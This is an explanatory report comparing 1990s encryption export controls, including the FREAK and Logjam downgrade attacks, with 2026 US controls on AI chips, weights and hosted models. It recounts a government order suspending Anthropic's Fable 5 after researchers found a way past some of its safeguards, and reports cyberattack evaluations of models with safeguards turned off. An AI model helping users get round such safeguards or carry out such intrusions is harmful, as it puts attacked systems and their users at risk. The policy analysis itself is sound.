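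The controls weakened a market for encryption that was already weak, and removing them was not enough to fix it. Diffie and Landau concede that companies would have paid for two editions if Americans had wanted security enough, and Netscape did pay for them. Encryption is also hard to sell early on, because a person gets little from it until most of the people they communicate with have it too. The years after 2000 are a partial test, because companies could then put strong encryption in every email program they sold, at home and abroad. Whittaker points out that the large email providers still left out the kind of protection that PGP offered.

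### The case that the controls worked

The NSA collects messages in bulk, so the controls could help it by keeping ordinary foreign traffic readable, even if a few careful people protected their messages. Until the end of 1999, most foreign users of American browsers had keys of 40 or 56 bits. To get stronger encryption, they had to know that theirs was weak and then find an add-on, which few people would think to do.

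The Bureau of Export Administration made a similar argument in 2001, writing that a core group of companies supplied much of the world's cryptography and that growth was concentrated in countries that generally shared American security concerns. A rule that reached those few companies could affect most users, even if many small products existed elsewhere. Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, also judge that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years.

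For most of those forty years, though, hardly anybody outside governments wanted encryption, so the controls succeeded easily. The 1990s were a harder test. The delay for ordinary foreign Web users lasted about five years, if it ran from Netscape's release in December 1994 to the new rules of January 2000. The Web first reached the public in those years, so the delay was a substantial gain for an agency that wanted time.

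What the NSA learned in those years is secret. The Economic Strategy Institute, which could not see the classified evidence, said the controls had "no discernible impact on national security". The bureau said the controls achieved their purpose, but it was judging its own programme. The controls probably helped with bulk interception. They were much less useful against a terrorist group or a foreign military, which had good reason to look for strong encryption and could download PGP.

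### Export-grade encryption in 2015

The controls also left a security weakness that outlasted them by fifteen years. When a browser connects to a secure website, it lists the encryption methods it supports, and the server picks one. In the 1990s, software makers added "export-grade" methods to these lists so that the weak and strong editions of their software could work together. Many servers still accepted the export-grade methods long after the law had changed.

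In March 2015 Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues at INRIA, the French institute where Doligez had found a 40-bit key twenty years earlier, announced an attack called FREAK. The attacker intercepts the browser's request to the server and changes it to ask for export-grade encryption. The server answers with a 512-bit public key. Because of a bug, many browsers accepted this key although they had not asked for it. The attacker then works out the matching secret key and can read or alter the traffic. *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) puts the cost of working out the key at about $100.

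Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015), at the University of Michigan, scanned the internet every day to see which servers still accepted the weak method.

| Servers that accepted export-grade keys | 3 March 2015 | 10 March 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Secure servers with certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 6.5% |
| All secure servers | 26.3% | 11.8% |
| Secure servers at the million most popular domains | 9.6% | 8.5% |

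*Attack of the week* (2015), a blog post by the cryptographer Matthew Green, explains why the first figure was so high. Most of the sites appeared to belong to content distribution networks such as Akamai, which deliver web pages for many other organisations. When a few of these companies changed their settings, the share fell by 30 percentage points in a week. The popular domains improved much more slowly because each operator had to act separately. On 10 March the websites of the US Senate and the Securities and Exchange Commission were still listed as at risk. A year later 1.8 percent of servers with trusted certificates still accepted the old keys.

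The second attack, Logjam, followed in May 2015. It targeted Diffie and Hellman's key exchange, in which the two sides openly agree on a prime number. Export-grade versions used primes of at most 512 bits. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, exploited the fact that most of the work of breaking an exchange depends only on the prime. After a week of calculations for one common prime, they could break any single exchange that used it in about 70 seconds. Ninety-two percent of the popular sites that accepted the weak exchange used one of two primes, and many versions of Apache, a widely used server program, came with one of them built in.

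This time the flaw was in the protocol itself. The server signed its reply, but the signed part did not include the method the server had chosen, so an attacker could pass off a weak exchange as a normal one. The attack worked on 8.4 percent of secure sites among the million most popular domains. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) reported that 14.8 percent of the servers that pass mail to one another over encrypted connections were also vulnerable. Threatpost counted a third attack on export-grade encryption within a year.

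Operators leave old options in place because doing so causes no visible problems, while removing one may cut off a customer with old equipment, who will complain. Modern browsers never requested export-grade encryption, so operators had little reason to notice that their servers still offered it. Many had never chosen to offer it, because it came with the software.

Kehl and colleagues call both weaknesses a direct result of splitting products into domestic and export editions. The controls were certainly a necessary cause, since nobody would have built such weak methods otherwise. But FREAK also depended on faulty browsers, Logjam depended on a badly designed protocol, and the industry had fifteen years to remove the weak methods. The surveys measured how many servers were exposed, not how many people lost money or secrets. Still, probably no official in 1992 considered that a 40-bit limit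 could affect the security of the Senate's website in 2015.

### Why the government gave way in 1999

On 16 September 1999 Vice President Al Gore announced that the government would drop most of its limits on retail encryption. Diffie and Landau list several pressures that led to this decision, and the timing of those pressures helps separate their effects.

The internet did the most to make the old policy costly. It created a large demand for encryption and made software much harder to keep inside a country. Open-source software, whose code anyone may read and change, was also hard to control. Licensing depends on a manufacturer who controls a finished product, but volunteers in many countries wrote open-source programs together. If an American group published an operating system with no encryption, foreign programmers could easily add it. Both pressures had been building for years, so they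 better explain why the policy was in trouble than why it fell that September.

The National Research Council's 1996 report had less effect than its reputation suggests. Many critics of the government expected the committee to support official policy because many of its members were former officials. The committee instead recommended that no law bar any form of encryption within the United States, that 56-bit products be easy to export, and that the government relax its controls in stages without abolishing them. It also found that people could debate the policy properly without classified information, which weakened the claim that outsiders would agree with the policy if they saw that information. Kehl and colleagues describe a powerful impact on the debate, but Diffie and Landau saw no immediate effect on policy. The government took two years to free 56-bit exports in general, and its reversal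 in 1999 went well beyond the committee's proposals.

Congress was the more immediate threat. Representative Bob Goodlatte's Security and Freedom through Encryption (SAFE) bill, first introduced in 1996, would have removed most of the export restrictions by law. It eventually had 258 sponsors in the House, a majority of the 435 members but 32 short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto if everyone voted. In 1999 the bill passed all five committees that had to consider it and was headed to the full House when the White House announced its own change to the rules. Blaze notes that Congress never enacted an encryption bill in the 1990s. By moving first, the administration gave the bill's supporters most of what they wanted but kept the power to write the rules.

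European policy mattered more for what came next. In April 1999 a report prepared for the European Parliament described Echelon, an American-led network that intercepted satellite and other communications. Many Europeans concluded that its purpose was commercial spying, and their governments became less willing to follow Washington on encryption. Germany announced in June that it would support strong encryption at home and for export, according to Reinhold. The European Union's decision to drop controls came nine months after Gore's announcement and so cannot have caused it, but the decision did lead to the further American concessions of July 2000.

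An appeals panel had ruled for Bernstein that May, and Diffie and Landau think officials also feared a similar ruling from the Supreme Court. But that case concerned source code, so it explains the special treatment of open-source programs better than it explains the freeing of ordinary products. The armed forces wanted a change because they hoped to save money by buying commercial software, and companies would not build strong security into products they couldn't export.

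Gore was also running for president and needed support from Silicon Valley, which disliked the controls. Diffie and Landau mention this only in a footnote and cite no evidence of how much it mattered, but it fits the choice of Gore to make the announcement.

Accounts differ on the role of the intelligence agencies. *The New York Times* reported that the White House had acted despite pressure from those agencies, the Justice Department and the FBI. But Diffie and Landau, in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*, write that the NSA approved both sets of changes in 2000. Both accounts could be true, since an agency can object to a decision and later help to carry it out. The NSA may also have had less to defend by then, because the government's proposals had moved away from bulk interception and towards the needs of the police, who want to read particular messages with a court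 order.

The growth of online commerce made some retreat from the controls very likely. The SAFE bill best explains why the retreat came in September 1999 and took the form of a regulation.

### What the government kept

The new rules required reviews and notices that kept officials well informed about encryption products, and companies often had to report their sales as well. Diffie and Landau doubted that the duty to notify the government about open-source code was constitutional. They also saw little use in it, since the intelligence agencies presumably watched the Web anyway.

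Exporters still needed licences for many sales to foreign governments and for network equipment such as high-end routers, which carry many people's traffic. In the 2000 fiscal year the bureau processed 1,094 licence applications for encryption, 37 percent fewer than the year before. It approved 842 of them, worth about $1.9 billion. Between January and September it also reviewed 1,077 products with keys longer than 64 bits and gave 65 percent of them the freer "retail" status. The rest still faced tighter rules, so decontrol was still incomplete.

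The arrangement survived the political reaction to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption a few weeks after the attacks, but neither the Bush administration nor other members of Congress supported him, and he quietly dropped the idea.

### The dispute over who won

Kehl and colleagues write that industry and civil-liberties groups won virtually everything they had asked for, and that strong encryption went on to support online banking, medical records and free expression. They were writing in 2015 for the think tank New America, and used this history to warn against new demands for government access.

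Meredith Whittaker, the president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, accepts that 1999 was a win, but a narrow one. Encrypting a connection hides a message from eavesdroppers, but the company at the other end can still read it. In 1997 the Clinton administration published a framework for electronic commerce that endorsed advertising as a source of revenue and placed no limits on how companies could track people. Companies were quick to encrypt payments and much slower to encrypt private conversations. Whittaker concludes that the legacy of the crypto wars was "to trade privacy for encryption".

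She also suggests that the security services could give up control of encryption because they could get the same information from companies. As evidence she cites BULLRUN, an NSA programme revealed by Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013. Under it, the NSA sought companies' cooperation and tried to undermine encryption where it could not get access. She says she has no hard proof that officials reasoned this way in 1999.

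Daniel Bernstein, who had sued the government over its controls, replied in a blog post called "The sins of the 90s", which he described as "questioning a puzzling claim about mass surveillance" (Bernstein, 2024). According to an AI-generated summary of the post, his main objections are that Whittaker does not explain how freeing encryption would have led to corporate surveillance, and that companies had helped governments watch people long before the 1990s. He also argues that campaigners at the time knew companies and criminals could threaten privacy too, and that Facebook did not owe its dominance to encryption, since its early connections were unencrypted.

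Bernstein's argument about cause is more convincing. Advertisers do not need strong encryption to track people, and the framework that left them free to do so came two years before the export rules changed. The order of events also weakens the claim that the 1999 change made the internet safe for companies in particular. According to Reinhold, the government had already lifted controls in 1998 on encryption of any strength for banks, insurers, health care and online commerce in 42 countries. In August 1999 the president's advisers complained that these changes had neglected individuals, and the new rules then covered them.

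Whittaker is right that permission to encrypt was not enough to protect people. She describes Jessica Burgess, a Nebraska mother who was sentenced to two years in prison after helping her daughter get an abortion in 2022. Much of the evidence came from Facebook messages that Meta gave to the police. Meta could read the messages because they were not encrypted, although export rules had stopped being an obstacle to encrypting them more than twenty years earlier.

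## Export controls on AI chips, model weights and hosted models

The encryption rules applied to finished programs, which anyone who had a copy could duplicate. An AI export control can restrict the chips that train and run a model, the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up), or access to a hosted model, which people use over the internet while the developer keeps the weights. These three differ greatly in how easily people abroad can copy them, make their own, or keep using them after the government objects.

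| | Copying it | Making an equivalent abroad | Cutting off someone who already has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption program of the 1990s | Almost free | A small team could do it | Impossible |
| AI chip | Requires an advanced factory | China is probably years behind | Difficult after delivery |
| Published weights | A download | Chinese laboratories publish their own | Impossible |
| Hosted model | Requires stealing the weights, or training another model on its answers | Chinese models are perhaps six months behind | Takes hours |

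### Chips

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. It later extended the restrictions to other countries that might pass chips on to China, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which is critical of the policy, says officials wanted American companies to reach the most powerful forms of AI first and China to progress more slowly. The Commerce Department has often used "is-informed" letters, which privately tell a company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Broader public rules often followed, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

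The government has since loosened some of these limits. It approved limited sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which outperforms the Chinese chips available to laboratories there, as Graylin and Rosenwasser write in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026). By July 2026 the Commerce Department had gone nine months without adding a name to its export blacklist, the longest gap since 2008, according to think-tank figures reported by S&P Global (2026). But it was also asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. Congress wants tighter rules. In early December, Faisal reported, it was moving to ban sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China and to require the location checks described earlier.

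Chip controls have a better chance of working than the encryption limits had, because a buyer who can't get an American chip has no equally good alternative supplier. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that American experts think China is six months or less behind in the most advanced models but probably years behind in making the chips. Chinese companies also seem to be short of chips. Brookings describes Chinese laboratories trying to get more performance out of limited computing power, and people are smuggling Nvidia processors into China, which they would not do if buyers there could get enough of them legally.

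Graylin and Rosenwasser think the controls failed, because the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening. They also cite OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, handled less than 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent of usage among its top models in 2026. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) blames better algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a grey market growing faster than the system meant to contain it.

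The OpenRouter figures are weak evidence, since developers may choose a Chinese model because it is cheap. The narrowing gap is also inconclusive, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would be if their developers could buy all the chips they wanted. But it does show how little the United States has gained from the controls, since a lead of several years in chips has given it a lead of only some months in models.

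The controls also give China a reason to build its own chip industry, and Brookings says the country is trying to build nearly every major part of the supply chain at home. When Washington allowed H200 sales, Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying the chips. Graylin and Rosenwasser take this as a sign that China is not racing for the most powerful AI regardless of the consequences. Beijing's response would also make sense if it expects Washington to cut off the supply again.

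### Weights and the AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, days before leaving office. The rule sorted countries into three tiers for chip exports. Eighteen close allies got preferential access, countries under an arms embargo got almost no access, and all others faced a cap on the computing power they could import. The rule also required export licences for model weights for the first time, if the developer kept the weights private and had trained the model with more computing power than the threshold discussed earlier.

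A licence for private weights mainly affects where a company can put its servers and which of its employees can handle the files. It does not affect the public. The weights of a hosted model never leave the developer's servers, as Rozenshtein points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), so a control on weights alone would not stop a foreigner from using the model.

The rule exempted open-weight models, although they spread most easily. A licence works only if someone can withhold the item, and the developer of an open-weight model has already released the weights. The export regulations also exclude software that is already widely available, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes. Officials could have required a licence before first publication, but that would have looked much like the scheme Bernstein challenged, and Chinese developers would still have been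 free to publish.

Even a very large model is easy to copy, but running it is harder. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes, which a one-gigabit connection can download in a little over six hours. Just to load the weights into memory takes 20 Nvidia H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes each.

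The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect. Allies in the middle tier had complained about it, and the Commerce Department said it "would have stifled American innovation". The administration did not replace the rule, so when officials wanted to restrict a model a year later, they had no existing category of controlled item to put it in.

### The order of 12 June 2026

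Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they were the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, including automated filters that blocked dangerous requests about computer security. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations to use in defending their systems.

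Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and foreigners living in the United States, except permanent residents. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone, leaving its older models available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained of the recall of a product used by "hundreds of millions of people".

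The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the result amounted to the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. Anthropic said it had seen only minor findings, which other companies' models could match.

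There may have been other reasons. Tech Policy Press mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but that account comes from a single source.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. It also exempted the foreign employees of Anthropic and those partners from the licence requirement for that model. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that the letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often.

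The department withdrew the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity. Sobhan reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

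### Whether answering a prompt is an export

An is-informed letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. The department had used such letters for chips, but never to control the use of an AI model. Bloomberg published this one on 16 June, which allowed lawyers to examine the two provisions Lutnick cited.

One was section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets the department require a licence when a controlled item might end up with the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. But the letter applied to every foreign person in the world, including Canadians, and did not specify what military-intelligence use officials feared. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities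 gave the department some factual basis for concern, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

The other provision, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. This description fits a new AI model better, but the department still had to treat use of the model as an export, which was the weakest part of its case.

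Under the export regulations, a "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export." A person who uses a hosted model sends a prompt and gets back an answer. The Harvard Law Review essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that answer as a release of the model, because the user never sees its weights, design or code. In 2016 the Commerce Department wrote that potential access to a technology is not a release. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it advised companies that using software remotely is not an export if the underlying technology or code is not transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026.

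The critics also point to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that the House passed in January 2026 to give the department power over remote access. They take the bill as a sign that the department does not already have that power. This is weak evidence at most, since legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that is in doubt.

The department might answer that foreigners with access to a model can copy it from its answers, by distillation. The essay compares this to ordinary software, where an engineer can work back from a program's object code to something like its source code. The regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, so the possibility of laborious copying has not been enough before to make access a deemed export. The comparison is helpful but inexact, because a rival that distils a model wants its abilities and does not need to reconstruct the original.

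Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using other controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. If a model gives a foreign user that kind of information, the answer itself could be the export, and the user has plainly received it. This would justify controls on dangerous answers, but to justify a ban on every foreign user, including those with harmless requests, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers. The letter also named the models without mentioning particular answers or the controlled items they might help someone build.

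The order was easiest to defend as applied to Anthropic's foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, since giving someone the weights probably is a release. Yet on 26 June the department exempted the company's foreign employees from the Mythos 5 requirement, while ordinary users of Fable 5 were still cut off. The exemption was practical, since some of those employees were probably needed to fix the safeguards.

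### The case for acting quickly

Whatever the legal merits, officials had reason to worry about what Mythos 5 could do. Anthropic says the model can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Chomsky's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models* reports that Senator Mark Warner said the head of the NSA had described controlled tests in which Mythos 5 got into almost all of the agency's cyber systems within hours. This account is second-hand, and the tests were secret. But Fable 5 was the same model, so only its safeguards kept those abilities from the public.

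Officials may have believed on that Friday that the safeguards had failed. If they were wrong, they could restore access within days, but they could not undo a successful attack on a bank or a power company. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks". The bureau had not consulted the State, Defense and Energy Departments, although it would have done so for a licence application. Kessler said an is-informed letter did not require consultation.

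Later evidence supports Anthropic on the danger of this finding. The company reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, identified the same software flaws. Anthropic had a strong incentive to minimise the problem, but anyone with the Amazon report and access to those models could check the claim. The company also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, found its old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Kessler named CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models. Any advice CAISI gave before the letter went out is not public.

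The order was also badly matched to the danger. It barred a Canadian using the model to protect a hospital but placed no legal limit on an American criminal. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), Martijn Rasser, of a Washington policy group, suggests requiring repair and monitoring for a narrow flaw and reserving emergency orders for acute threats. A new agency would check the claimed danger within 72 hours and have to publish its reasons within 30 days. This would have helped in June, although by Sacks's account the government first asked for a repair.

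Some people suspected that the government's June order against Anthropic reflected a grudge. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year after it sought limits on military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. The suspicion looked stronger in mid-June, when the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. Two weeks later, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. However, that request came before the model's general release, whereas Anthropic received a legal order after its own general release.

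### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement (The Next Web, 2026).

Legion argued that no statute gave the department this power. It also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court's February 2026 decision against the administration's emergency tariffs had involved the same doctrine. Legion also argued that a model's answers are "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from the president's emergency economic powers. That exemption is in a different statute from the one Lutnick cited, so it would matter more if the government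 tried to justify the order under its sanctions powers, which already cover some cloud services.

Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a 31 July notice from the company's lawyers. No judge ruled on whether answering a prompt can be an export, so the department can still use that theory against the next model. The three encryption lawsuits also left their main question open, but they produced some opinions over several years, whereas Legion's lasted only a few weeks.

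### Reactions abroad

The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. European lawmakers spoke of a "kill switch" and called for the European Union to develop its own AI.

Graylin and Rosenwasser write that three suppliers of other models made announcements in response to the order. The day after it, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone download and run it, and advertised access without borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Qwen, an open-weight model from China's Alibaba. Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, promoted its Fugu Ultra as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

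Sakana's slogan was clearly a response to the order. But a model like GLM-5.2 takes far longer than a day to develop, so the order can only have affected when Z.ai released it and how Z.ai advertised it. The same is true of Rio's model. Kimi K3 was released a month later, but Moonshot must have been working on it well before June.

The OpenRouter figures cannot show that customers left American models because of the order either, since they mostly cover the period before it. Comparing usage in the weeks before 12 June with the weeks after 1 July would be a better test. Even that could miss the main effect, because a ministry or a bank may take years to change suppliers.

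Such a reaction can unfold slowly, as it did with satellite navigation. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that the United States degraded the civilian signal of its Global Positioning System until 2000, and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on alternatives. Few governments could do the same for AI, because the cost of training a leading model at least doubles every year. An open-weight model is a much cheaper way to guard against losing access, and CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, observes that no government can suddenly ban its use everywhere. China could still stop its companies from publishing future models.

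The order also divided the president's supporters. By the end of June, Sacks was warning that restricting access to the best American models could undercut the administration's AI strategy, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Two weeks earlier he had defended the action against Anthropic as a last resort.

### Review before release

The government already had a voluntary way to examine new models. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test theirs before release (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, 2026). On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that told the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers could give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release and work with officials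 to choose trusted partners for early use. The order stated that it created no mandatory licence, but ten days later the Commerce Department imposed one on Anthropic.

It is therefore hard to say how voluntary the framework is. Kessler warned the House committee that his bureau could restrict the models of a company that ignored the order's procedure, and referred to "tools at our disposal" for doing so. Key recovery was voluntary in much the same sense, since companies could decline it but then faced tighter export limits.

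The White House finished the framework around the beginning of August and planned to show the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Academics in the NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers had a published procedure and an advisory committee to appeal to. A company whose model goes through the 2026 review may have equivalent protections, but its customers and competitors can't tell.

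The NSA's role is even less clear. Defense One (2026) reported that Kosiba, an NSA official, said that August that there were many conversations with the leading AI companies, but did not say whether any had given the agency an unreleased model. In December, VandeHei wrote in Axios that the agency sometimes slows the release of models, and he compared its reviews to "a secret regulatory regime". He approved of the reviews but did not know why the administration keeps them secret.

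VandeHei said the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", but he named no models and gave no dates. He might have been referring mostly or entirely to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, in which case his statement would add little to what was already public. A summary by interstice (2026), in *[Linkpost] The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* attributes the rejections to the NSA acting in private, but VandeHei attributed them to the administration, which could mean the Commerce Department.

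The practical argument for involving the NSA is that VandeHei considers it the only federal agency with the staff and skills to test the best models for dangerous abilities. CAISI has only about 30 employees and has received roughly $30 million since 2024, by Rasser's count, though it has completed more than 40 evaluations. But the NSA's conflict of interest applies here too, since it breaks into foreign computer systems and may want some of the abilities it is supposed to test for. CAISI would be better suited than the NSA to publish findings if Congress gave it enough money and some independence from the commerce secretary, who can currently replace its leaders.

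### A switch that the encryption officials never had

Nobody could take Zimmermann's PGP back once it was on the internet. By contrast, a single letter in June 2026 was enough to end worldwide access to two AI models on the same day, because Anthropic obeyed it and controlled the computers that every user depended on.

The order also affected Americans, because Anthropic could not separate them from foreign users. The encryption rules had similarly left many Americans with the weaker edition. The 1996 rules accepted address checks for encryption downloads, but such checks would not have satisfied the June letter, which also covered foreigners inside the United States.

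Open-weight models are much more like PGP. The law firm Paul Weiss warns that action after release may not work against them. Woodward and Rogoyski see the same problem that defeated the encryption controls, since people can copy model weights and encryption software at almost no cost. Foreign encryption programs were better substitutes, though. One with a sound 128-bit cipher protected a message as well as an American program did, whereas in July 2026 the best open-weight model was still well behind the best hosted ones on the tasks that worried the Commerce Department.

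That month, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network, where an intruder needed 32 steps to succeed. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models did so six or seven times. In a separate test on 41 recent flaws in a widely used piece of browser software, Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the best hosted models did so about 20 times on average.

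A ban on foreign access to the best hosted models could therefore deny attackers abroad a real advantage, at least for some months. But the testers had turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, while the public abroad only ever had Fable 5 with its filters on. The testers also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so a criminal may find it more useful than Fable 5 even though it is less capable. The restriction made more sense for Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, than for Fable 5, yet the government kept Fable 5 off the market longest.

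The US government cannot shut off Kimi K3. It can make the model more expensive to run by limiting the supply of advanced chips, but this does little to stop a small group that needs only one copy, because the group could rent machines from a data centre that already has them.

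## How Microsoft fought Netscape and how the courts judged it

Unlike the export controls on encryption, which restricted what American companies could send abroad, the antitrust case against Microsoft concerned how a company with a domestic monopoly tried to keep a rival's program away from its customers.

The government claimed that Microsoft had protected its operating-system monopoly unfairly, not that it had won it unfairly. The monopoly rested on the huge number of programs written for Windows. Programs written for Navigator and Java would run on other systems too, but developers would write them only if they expected a great many people to use Navigator. Microsoft therefore needed only to take enough users from Navigator that developers lost interest, or, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia put it, to "neutralize it as a platform". It didn't need to bankrupt Netscape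 or earn anything from its own browser, Internet Explorer. On this theory, the fight over browsers harmed competition in operating systems.

### The offer of June 1995

Microsoft tried persuasion first. On 21 June 1995 its representatives offered Netscape's chief executive, James Barksdale, a "special relationship". Netscape would build its Windows 95 products on Microsoft's internet technology and stop offering developers its own APIs on Windows 95, but it could keep the browser business on the Mac and other systems. In return it would get technical information early, including an API it needed to finish Navigator for Windows 95. According to the trial judge, a Microsoft representative told Barksdale that the meeting's outcome would decide whether Netscape got this API at once or in three months. Netscape declined. The API arrived in late October, two months after Windows 95 went on sale,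 and Netscape missed most of the holiday season. The appeals court did not rely on this episode when it found Microsoft liable, but the meeting shows that Microsoft was worried about Netscape's APIs within about six months of Navigator's release.

Microsoft then set out to build a competitive browser. Its browser team grew from five or six developers in early 1995 to more than 1,000 in 1999, and the company spent over $100 million a year on the project. As late as June 1995, Microsoft planned to charge for Internet Explorer as part of an add-on package. It later decided to give the browser away, whereas Netscape earned a significant part of its revenue from browser licences.

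Microsoft's executives doubted that a good free browser would be enough. They relied on studies that found people mostly used whichever browser was easiest to reach and rarely switched. Most people got their browser with a new computer or from their internet provider. Downloading one was slow and intimidated beginners, and people used fewer than 2 percent of the discs that companies mailed out in bulk. About 40 million people started using the internet in 1997 and 1998, so a company that controlled the two main routes could win most of these newcomers without converting any Navigator users.

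### The test for monopolisation

From a century of earlier cases, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit drew a series of questions:

1. Does the company have monopoly power, meaning that it can profitably charge well above the competitive price?
2. Has the government shown that a particular act harmed competition, and so consumers, rather than just a competitor?
3. If so, can the company offer a genuine justification, such as lower costs or a better product?
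4. If it can, has the government rebutted that justification?
5. If the justification stands, has the government shown that the harm outweighs the benefit?

The judges cared about the effect of an act. They used evidence of intent only to understand what the effect was likely to be.

Windows would have had over 80 percent of the market even if Apple's computers were counted. Microsoft objected that the government could not leave Navigator and Java out of the market and then accuse the company of suppressing them as competitors. The appeals court saw no contradiction, because the law also protects competitors that are not ready yet. A market includes only products that buyers could switch to fairly soon if prices rose, and nobody could yet replace Windows with a browser.

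The trial judge found further evidence in Microsoft's prices. A Microsoft study suggested that the company could charge $49 for an upgrade to Windows 98, but that $89 would bring in the most revenue, and Microsoft chose $89. This is weak evidence by itself, since most companies would do the same. Microsoft also set the price of Windows 98 without considering what rival systems cost, which is stronger evidence.

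One of Microsoft's restrictions illustrates the remaining questions. It barred computer makers from changing what happened when a customer first turned on a new computer. Before the ban, many computer makers inserted a sign-up program that listed internet providers, and many of those providers supplied Navigator. The ban ended this promotion, so Navigator had fewer users and developers had less reason to write for it. Microsoft did not deny that the ban reduced competition with Internet Explorer, so the government had shown harm.

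Microsoft's main justification for the ban was that the lawful owner of a copyright could use it as it wished. The court said this argument "borders upon the frivolous", since owning a baseball bat does not excuse a person from liability for what they do with it. Microsoft also said that customers valued Windows because it was stable and consistent. But a sign-up program did not alter the Windows code, and the only evidence Microsoft cited was one of its own documents. The court held the ban illegal because Microsoft had no valid justification to weigh against the harm.

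The court upheld a similar Microsoft rule, which prohibited computer makers from replacing the Windows desktop with their own screen, or with Navigator's, as soon as the computer finished starting up. A few large makers had written programs that did this. The court accepted that hiding the whole desktop drastically changed Microsoft's work, and that preventing it outweighed a marginal harm to competition.

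### Terms for computer makers

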